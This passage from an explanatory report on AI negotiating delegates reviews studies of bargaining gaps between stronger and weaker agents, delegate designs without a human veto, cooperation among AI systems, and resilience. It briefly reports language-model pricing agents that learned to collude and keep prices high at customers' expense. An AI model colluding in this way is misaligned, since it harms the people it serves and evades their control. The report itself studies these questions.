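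For research, Anthropic ran three more versions of the market. In two of the four versions, each person was equally likely to be represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, or by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

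People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Random choices would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The trial was small, and the participants all worked for one AI company. Still, people who don't notice a loss of about 13% have no reason to demand a better agent.

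*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulated shopping. Larger versions of the Qwen model got better deals as both buyers and sellers. The seller's model also affected the outcome more than the buyer's model did, so a better agent might help a shop more than a customer.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies, a baseline service for everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability, but says an easy solution is unlikely. An insurer with a stronger agent would have little reason to accept being limited to agents of similar ability unless a regulator required it.

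### What happens when the delegates are equal

Giving people equally capable AI delegates might benefit everyone. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips with private values and took turns proposing swaps. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players could always ignore the AI and act for themselves.

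| Kind of help | Change in group's gains, as a share of the maximum | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor: the AI suggests a move and the player decides | +0.6 percentage points | 44% |
| Coach: the player drafts a move and the AI comments | +2.6 points | 15% |
| Delegate: the AI acts and the player cannot veto it | +8.4 points | 19% |

In an earlier study, groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the possible gains. Only the delegate produced a statistically significant improvement, and it was no longer significant after correcting for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). Players who acted for themselves also gained when others used delegates, because these delegates proposed trades that were better for both sides. People with an advisor or coach often changed or ignored the AI's ideas and returned to cautious, even swaps.

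The design may have favoured the delegate. The AI took about ten seconds of a sixty-second turn to respond, which left people less time to consider its advice. The game also rewarded only the value of the chips, so it could not show whether people had good reasons to prefer even swaps.

The result supports delegates as a way to make people richer, but is less encouraging for human influence. Groups did best under the arrangement without a player veto, and a company seeing this might remove the veto from its own product. But more than twice as many players preferred the advisor, so customers might resist the change.

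Even if everyone had an equally good AI delegate, people would be left with the bargaining power they already had. If an AI agent can do a supermarket buyer's job for $25 per negotiation, even the best delegate could not get her much more than that for the same work. Delegates therefore mostly shift the competition to who has the stronger agent and who has more to offer.

Delegates might still help people act together. An honest delegate would tell each of two competing insurers that it could gain by dropping human review, but delegates for 500 insurers might negotiate and monitor a deal that human managers would find too complicated. Sceptics worry that cleverer negotiators would instead find better threats and more reasons to distrust a compromise. Neither *Project Deal* nor Zhu and colleagues' game tested either possibility, because their agents traded goods rather than negotiating shared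 rules.

Deployment rules could make delegates fairer by requiring companies to report how customers with different agents fare, since customers may not notice a difference. A capability limit that applied to companies and customers alike could narrow the gap in the quality of their agents, though not the gap in numbers. Badly designed rules could also weaken delegates. For example, an insurer that refused all unknown agents for security reasons would shut out its customers' delegates as well as fraudsters' agents.

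### AI that expects others to react

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that developers train and test AI as if the world would not react to it. In one of their scenarios, three competing booking systems, each doing exactly what its designers asked, make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables.

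They describe the effect of making a system better at its training task as the sum of two parts:

change in real performance = direct benefit + effect of other people's and systems' reactions.

If a new tactic would win a booking service's users ten more tables a night, but rivals' reactions lose them fourteen, the users end up with four fewer tables than before. Trivedi and colleagues prove that an improvement can backfire this way, but they assume that the reactions are harmful and large, so the proof doesn't establish how often it would happen.

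Cooperation, in their sense, is the process by which a society moves towards good equilibria and away from bad ones. An equilibrium is a pattern that lasts because nobody gains by changing alone, such as two insurers that have both dropped human review. They propose three changes to AI research:

- Researchers would test systems against people and AI agents that adapt, instead of against fixed benchmarks.
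- They would design institutions, such as rules for bidding and reputation, along with the agents that use them.
- They would measure how AI affects people's skills and choices as a standard part of testing.

The third change addresses disempowerment most directly. A hospital, for example, would test whether an AI system improved diagnoses and whether, several years later, the hospital's radiologists could still spot errors without the system.

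Critics of designing for many AI systems argue that one well-aligned system would be safer, because many systems can collude, deadlock or lower their standards to compete. Trivedi and colleagues reply that even a single system would operate among people, companies and other software that respond to it. If its alignment were slightly wrong, no rival or independent check would limit the damage. Even if it could predict everyone's reactions perfectly, it would lack legitimacy if people could not contest its decisions. This is a good answer for any system that shares the world with others, but it is less decisive against the idea of one system powerful enough to prevent all rivals, though people would then depend entirely on that system's goals.

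Another objection is that markets will produce cooperation without special effort, because people will abandon systems that treat them badly. Trivedi and colleagues answer that this works when partners meet repeatedly, recognise each other and can punish bad behaviour. AI agents are often anonymous, and companies can retrain or rename them. In some experiments, pricing agents based on language models learned to keep prices high without being told to collude.

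Those pricing agents also show a weakness in the proposal, because they cooperate very well with each other at their customers' expense. Trivedi and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a process as cooperation only if it selects good outcomes, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are good. Companies may also not want to build the proposed agents, because most diners would choose the booking service that gets them a table.

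The position paper reports no trial of its approach. A stage gate could create demand for such a trial by requiring companies to test agents in a closed market before release. Identity rules would meet some of the conditions for cooperation by letting agents recognise each other and remember who had cheated. But a rule that cut most links between agents to stop errors from spreading could also prevent the repeated dealings through which they learn to cooperate.

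### Resilience and gradual adoption

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to change much more slowly than AI does. By "normal" they mean technologies like electricity and the internet, which transformed society as people and organisations learned to use them. In slides with the same title for a World Bank audience, Narayanan expected AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

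Kapoor and Narayanan's main remedy is resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In May 2026, they used cybersecurity as their best example in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have been better than people at finding certain software flaws. Society coped because defenders used the same tools, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, and software makers became better at fixing them. The transition was still painful, and teenagers knocked major websites offline during it.

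Kapoor and Narayanan oppose relying on access limits because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. A government that tried to maintain the gap would need ever stronger powers over what people may publish and build. They acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to act together, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order.

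Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, on 10 November. They announced a research organisation called STABL and argued that resilience "must become central". They accepted that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but warned against making the preservation of existing arrangements a goal in itself.

Evidence from 2026 supports their view of adoption more strongly than their timetable. Few British businesses used AI extensively by June. AI agents spread faster at large companies, but that is still compatible with a transition that takes many years.

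The pace of AI itself is harder to reconcile with a timescale of decades. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. By November, METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the speed-up it had found at Anthropic. Kapoor and colleagues reply that progress on tasks with checkable answers is weaker evidence about open-ended work, and that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by frontier agents. But those tests came before the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in November. The kind of break Narayanan described now looks closer than it did in July.

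Slow adoption also isn't enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, because small steps can add up, as they did when the ministry cut its caseworkers 5% at a time. Gradual change gives people more chances to object, but this only helps if they use them.

Resilience can work against human influence, depending on how an institution achieves it. A benefits office with three AI suppliers and automatic backups could survive almost any technical failure without employing any caseworkers. An office that kept enough trained staff to take over from the AI systems would also be resilient, and the state would still need people. Kapoor and Narayanan developed their argument mainly for misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, where it matters less whether resilience depends on people.

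The resilience approach has plenty of historical support, but it hasn't been tested against a slow loss of influence. The exercise in which insurers process claims for a day without their main AI supplier would be a useful start, provided they couldn't switch to another supplier. Deployment rules that require such exercises fit the approach well, but limits on open-weight models conflict with it because schools, hospitals and small towns may need those models to defend themselves.
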